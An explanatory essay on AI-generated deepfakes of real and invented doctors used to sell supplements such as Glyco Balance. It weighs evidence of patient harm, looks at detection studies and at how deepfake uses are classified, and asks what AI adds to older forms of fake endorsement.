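The specialist in the video Janis saw was Jonathan Shaw, deputy director of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne. According to the medical news site AusDoc, he was on holiday on K'gari, an island off Queensland, in late 2024 when patients began phoning the institute to ask about a treatment they thought he had recently discussed. Shaw was trying to remember which interviews or podcasts he might have done when his son sent him a link to the video.

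The link led to a Facebook advertisement for people with type 2 diabetes. In the video behind it, a fake Shaw told a fake Karl Stefanovic, a well-known television presenter, that metformin was not enough to manage the disease and that doctors who still prescribed it were "idiots". Metformin is one of the main drugs for type 2 diabetes, and doctors have used it for decades. The fake Shaw also falsely claimed that Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had approved the supplement. Shaw told InSight+, the Medical Journal of Australia's news site, that the product cost between A$300 and A$400.

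The institute received dozens of calls, some from people asking where to buy the supplement and others from people who wanted to stop their medication. ABC News' *Scammers using AI-generated videos of doctors to peddle supplements* (2024) reported that Shaw had to reassure his patients that they were on the right drug. During a consultation, a patient he had treated for many years asked why Shaw kept prescribing metformin when he had been on Facebook "saying how bad metformin is".

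Several people at the Baker Institute complained to Facebook about the advertisement, warning of the risk to patients' health, apparently without effect. Then the institute's lawyers complained that it infringed the institute's intellectual property, and Facebook removed it within two or three hours. New versions kept appearing, and on 9 December 2024 the institute published a warning, *Deepfake videos* (2024).

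### Incident 895

Incident 895 concerns advertising for the same supplement in New Zealand, which used the face of Sir Jim Mann, an endocrinologist and professor at the University of Otago. According to NZ Herald's *Diabetes expert alarmed fake news scam uses AI image* (2025), a Facebook page called Smart Hemp Gummies posted a video that looked and sounded like a clip from 1News, a national television news programme, along with a false online news story. The video and the story urged people with type 2 diabetes to stop taking metformin and switch to natural products, namely Glyco Balance.

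Mann learned of the video from a text message on a Monday morning, and many more texts and emails followed. Some people warned him that he had been the victim of a scam. Others congratulated him on his discovery and on exposing other doctors as frauds, and asked where they could get the product. Those who believed the video included "very reasonable, intelligent people", some of whom he knew well.

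That is good evidence that the video convinced people, including some who should have been hard to fool, but it doesn't show that any of them changed their treatment. Although Mann feared that people would become ill, the Herald does not report that any patient stopped taking metformin because of the video.

The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Shaw (880), Mann (895) and Swan (1076), although sellers used all three men to advertise Glyco Balance. These entries are older than the batch in the February 2026 analysis, so anyone who looks only at that batch will miss the database's best evidence that fake doctors can endanger patients.

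### Has anyone stopped taking their medicine?

At least one man, whom ABC names as David Bell, stopped taking his prescribed medication after an article that appeared to be by Norman Swan came up on his laptop. Bell has diabetes and lives in a retirement village in Melbourne. The article advised readers to give up metformin and take Glyco Balance. Bell later told Swan that he had believed it because Swan was "an authority".

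Bell read an article rather than watching a deepfake video. Someone may have used AI to write it, but a person could have written it just as easily, and it needed only Swan's name. His is the clearest case of a patient abandoning treatment, but it is weak evidence about deepfakes in particular. ABC does not report how long Bell went without metformin or whether his health suffered.

The evidence about videos comes from Rinki Murphy, a diabetes specialist at the University of Auckland who also works for Health NZ, New Zealand's public health service. In Health NZ's warning about fake images and videos of her, she said that people had contacted her to say they had stopped their diabetes medication and sent money for other products, "all because they thought I recommended it". She heard this directly from patients and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But she did not say how many people had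 contacted her, and it is unclear whether each of them had watched a video or only seen a picture with text.

Other reports from New Zealand are vaguer. In *Fears deepfake adverts for medicines putting people at risk*, Helyer Donaldson quotes Jo McClintock, president of the country's diabetes research society, who knew of at least three doctors whose names and images scammers had used. Several patients had apparently bought the supplements. McClintock mentioned the risk of patients stopping their medication, but did not say she knew of any who had.

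A few days without metformin will rarely cause an emergency in someone with type 2 diabetes. The danger is blood sugar that stays too high for months or years, which can damage the eyes and kidneys. Someone who feels no worse after switching to a supplement may conclude that the supplement works. Glaucoma is similar because it damages the optic nerve without pain. SmarterArticles argues that a patient who gives up eye drops after seeing a deepfake like Divya Perumal's may permanently lose sight. This is medically sound, but the article does not identify anyone it has happened to.

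Delayed care is harder still to document. If a woman tries a cream for six months before seeing a doctor about her swollen legs, her medical record will probably show only the date of her first appointment. To find such delays, doctors would have to ask new patients what they had tried and where they had heard of it. The October 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* found very little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation, including medical deepfakes, to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. It also warned that gaps in the literature it covered don't prove that nobody has studied the subject. Bell's and Murphy's accounts show that some people act on such advice, but not how many or what happens to them.

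### What was in the bottles

The label on Janis's bottle gave the dose as 204 milligrams, while the advertisement had promised 800. The seller's claims were inconsistent, but only a laboratory could have established what was in the bottle. The listed ingredients of Glyco Balance also changed from one website to another, so a pharmacist could not have relied on them to check for interactions with a customer's other drugs. Janis gained a few kilos while taking it. Shaw said he had no idea whether the product was harmful.

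Medicines regulators have repeatedly found strong prescription steroids hidden in creams sold as herbal or natural, often for eczema. These creams can earn sincere praise because steroids calm inflamed skin quickly. But steroids thin the skin if used for too long, and the inflammation can return badly when the person stops. Parents may unknowingly treat a baby's face with a drug that a doctor would prescribe only with great caution.

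There is no known laboratory test of Svelta Venastra, the lipedema cream in incident 1341. Its seller may have had less reason to add a steroid than the seller of an eczema cream, because a steroid would not treat the fat under the skin, but this is a guess about motive. Holland reported that the cream did not help her, but she did not report that it injured her.

Some advertised products may not exist. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* describes a supplement called "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max", which an invented doctor recommended for hair, nails and joints. Hallam, a British marketing agency, found no trace of it online. If the supplement doesn't exist, it can't poison anyone, but a seller could still take money for it.

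### The damage to the copied doctor

Shaw estimated that the staff time spent dealing with the deepfake of him cost more than A$10,000. Doctors without an institute's staff to help have to do this work themselves, as David Taylor-Robinson and his children did when they reported fakes of him to TikTok.

The false claim of TGA approval also created a legal risk for Shaw. Australian doctors face significant penalties for saying that the regulator has approved a product when it hasn't. If somebody had complained, Shaw would have had to prove that he was not the man in the video, which he thought "may not be easy". The institute therefore wrote to both the TGA and the agency that regulates health professionals. InSight+ doesn't report any complaint against him. Whyte raised a similar possibility with Axios, that patients who came to harm could sue the doctor whose face they had seen. Such a claim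 ought to fail, since the doctor did nothing, but defending it would still take time and money.

Deepfakes damage doctors' reputations, but the damage is hard to measure. Shaw said the video made him look "a little bit like a second-hand car salesman". Many patients already suspect that drug companies pay doctors for their prescriptions, and a doctor who seems to be selling his own supplement confirms the suspicion. Even the people who congratulated Mann didn't help his reputation, because they admired him for insulting his colleagues. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred certain social media accounts from using the name, face and voice of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty in such videos, according to SmarterArticles. An injunction like this can protect a doctor's identity without anyone having to calculate the damage.

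### Trust in real advice

It would be good if people stopped believing doctors in Facebook advertisements for supplements, because they would save money. The loss of trust becomes harmful when they also stop believing real doctors. Shaw's patient seemed close to that when asking about metformin, but still had enough trust to keep the appointment and ask.

Shaw believes that people who learn about the fakes trust health information in general less. According to The Next Web, Hallam's study of health videos on TikTok quotes Frankie Swords, NHS England's national medical director, as saying that many clinicians report seeing more patients who feel "worried and confused due to false advice". Neither statement is a measurement, and false advice also comes from relatives, newspapers and real doctors. A proper test would ask the same patients how much they trust their own doctor before they see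 a deepfake, after they see it, and again after they learn that it is fake.

Deepfakes also discourage real doctors from giving advice online. Colleagues told Shaw that they now refuse to make educational videos because someone could use the footage to train AI. Shaw thinks he already has too much material online for such caution to matter in his case. If many specialists follow his colleagues' example, patients who search for a rare disease will find fewer real doctors among the fake ones.

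### Athni's classification

How a deepfake harms people depends partly on what its maker wants from them. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), an article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, sorts fake doctors by their use. *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026) gives four of these uses as examples: product endorsements, disinformation, engagement farming and phishing. The classification may contain others. Engagement farming means posting whatever attracts views and followers, which the account's owner can later turn into money. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or card details.

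The fake Shaw, an impersonation of a real doctor, fits two of the four because he endorsed a product and spread disinformation about metformin. Only the endorsement brought in money directly, but the disinformation was probably more dangerous because it could lead patients to stop taking metformin. Someone who takes a useless supplement alongside the drug is still receiving treatment. The seller had a commercial reason to attack metformin, since a patient who is satisfied with it doesn't need a replacement.

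WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, found a TikTok avatar posing as an invented doctor and promoting a "natural extract" as better than the weight-loss drug Ozempic. The video sent viewers to an Amazon page that described the product as an aid to relaxation. The video is also a product endorsement, and the comparison with Ozempic makes it disinformation as well. This classification therefore groups the avatar with Shaw, although nobody's reputation suffered and no real doctor's patients were misled. The October 2026 review separates impersonated doctors from invented ones, and anyone studying harm to doctors needs that distinction as well as Athni's.

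Deepfake doctors are also used for engagement farming and phishing. Science Feedback found a TikTok account where a fake Garth Davis, a real weight-loss doctor, told viewers that poor sleep and cravings were signs of too much sugar in the body. An account that posts such clips without selling anything is probably farming engagement. Meleck's case, in which a fake doctor persuaded her to hand over her banking details, was closer to phishing, although the scammer had also recommended an investment.

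### Can people recognise a fake?

In most tests, people tell real from fake only a little better than chance. A meta-analysis from late 2024, which SmarterArticles cites, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that they were right 55.54% of the time, where guessing would normally give 50%. The papers covered text, images, sound and video, so the average is a poor guide to any one kind of fake. In February 2025 iProov, which sells identity checks, tested 2,000 people in Britain and the United States, and only 0.1% of them, about two people, classified every item correctly. A perfect score is a very strict standard, so the more useful finding is that people were about 60% confident whether they were right or wrong.

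People do much better with politicians. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, online participants watched real and fabricated speeches by presidents. They recognised 83% of the deepfakes voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice. It probably helps that most people know how a president talks and what he is likely to say, while few know this about a professor of diabetes. The participants were also looking for fakes, unlike someone scrolling through Facebook.

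The lower score for computer-generated voices matters because supplement sellers commonly use voice cloning. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites a study by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Joel Bervell, an American doctor whom scammers have impersonated, thought his fake looked like him but didn't sound like him. SmarterArticles points out that most viewers can't make that comparison because they have never heard the real voice.

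A patient can compare the voice in an ad with her own doctor's, but that may not help much if she mistakes a clone for the real person as often as Barrington's listeners did.

### Does a doctor's endorsement work?

In an online experiment about cancer prevention, Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, compared people who saw a deepfake of a health expert making false claims with people who read disinformation as text and with a control group. The deepfake left people with more false beliefs than the text did. Overall, it did not change whether people intended to check the facts, but it discouraged checking among those for whom the subject was personally relevant. It was also especially misleading for people who said they cared about accuracy.

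Those last two findings are worrying because people with a disease have the most reason to care whether a claim about it is true. Janis looked Shaw up before ordering, and learning that he really was a leading expert on diabetes persuaded her to buy. She had not checked whether he had made the video.

However, Lee and Hameleers compared a deepfake video with a text, not with an ordinary video, so an actor in a white coat might have misled people just as well. Their expert also wasn't a well-known public figure, so the experiment can't show how much a familiar face adds to the effect.

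A speaker's clothes and apparent age seem to make some difference to how convincing viewers find a health video. In *The Impact of Avatar Appearance on the Persuasiveness of a Short Video*, people aged 18 to 59 found avatars in white coats more persuasive than avatars in hoodies when the subject was exercise. The coats had less effect than in an earlier study of patients, perhaps because patients care more about what a doctor wears. For *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned Chinese adults face to face in May and June 2024 about videos with AI-generated and human doctors. The paper on epistemic disruption cites their study as showing that viewers trust older-looking AI doctors more. It also suggests that the makers of deepfakes deliberately exploit this, which goes too far because a study of viewers can't show what sellers intend.

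*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* found in two randomised experiments that an AI avatar could be as effective as a human at telling patients what to do after dental treatment, provided that it was carefully designed and its use of AI was carefully disclosed. An avatar could presumably get false instructions across too.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that flaws in deepfaked faces and voices made a message less credible. The effect was measurable but subtle, which fits the case of the woman in Montenegro who mistook a crude fake of Dobričanin for a real recommendation.

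All these experiments measured what people recognised, believed, trusted or intended. They did not measure whether people bought a product, or whether patients came to harm by stopping a drug or putting off an appointment. It would be unethical to tell diabetics to stop taking metformin to see how many obey, but researchers could offer a harmless product with and without a fake doctor's endorsement, count the orders, and then cancel them and explain the deception.

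### What does AI add?

Every kind of harm to patients described here could have happened without AI. Sellers were inventing doctors and misquoting real ones long before deepfakes, and David Bell stopped taking his medicine because of an article. Any argument that the harm is new has to rest on cost, the power of a face and voice, or the use of a patient's own doctor.

A convincing fake video used to be expensive, but according to ABC a seller can now make one with a laptop and a program that costs a few dollars. Older kinds of fake, such as a false quotation beside a photograph, already cost almost nothing. Cost is the most common argument about deepfakes, and people often overstate it. John Cormack, a retired British doctor who worked on a 2024 investigation of deepfakes for the medical journal The BMJ, said that making videos is far cheaper than researching and developing a product. That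 is true, but it was just as true of forged newspaper testimonials, so it is fairer to compare deepfakes with older fakes.

Because AI video is cheap, it can be worth copying people who are not widely famous. Shaw says that most people have never heard of him, so a lookalike would have been a poor investment even if a seller could have found one. With AI, the seller of Glyco Balance could copy a broadcaster and a Melbourne specialist in Australia, then a professor from Otago in New Zealand. Kathy Sundstrom of IDCARE, an Australian service for victims of scams, told InSight+ that as people became wary of celebrity endorsements, scammers seemed to be turning to respected people such as doctors. If she is right, cheap production helped the sellers get around that wariness.

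AI also makes it easy to produce a lot of material. The October 2026 review describes a study in which researchers used a language model to write 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos on TikTok, from a sample of 1,198. TikTok disputes the result and points out that Hallam is a marketing agency with a commercial interest. Even if the figure is right, more videos don't necessarily mean more victims, since many compete for the same viewers.

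There is better, though still limited, evidence that a face and voice make a false claim more convincing. Lee and Hameleers found that a deepfake misled people more than text did, and Mann's acquaintances believed his fake. But video could persuade people before AI. AI lets sellers use a real doctor's face and voice without consent, but it adds little when the doctor is invented, because an actor could have played the part.

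I find the argument about a patient's own doctor the strongest, although it applies to the fewest people. Normally, a patient who believes a supplement advertisement has to trust a stranger over her doctor. In the fake video, Shaw himself seemed to admit, in his own voice, that the advice he had given his patients for years was wrong. A patient who read the same claim in a written quotation might suspect that a journalist had misunderstood him. The patient who saw the video asked Shaw about it, so he could explain. Another patient might have quietly stopped taking the tablets, and Shaw would probably never have learned why.
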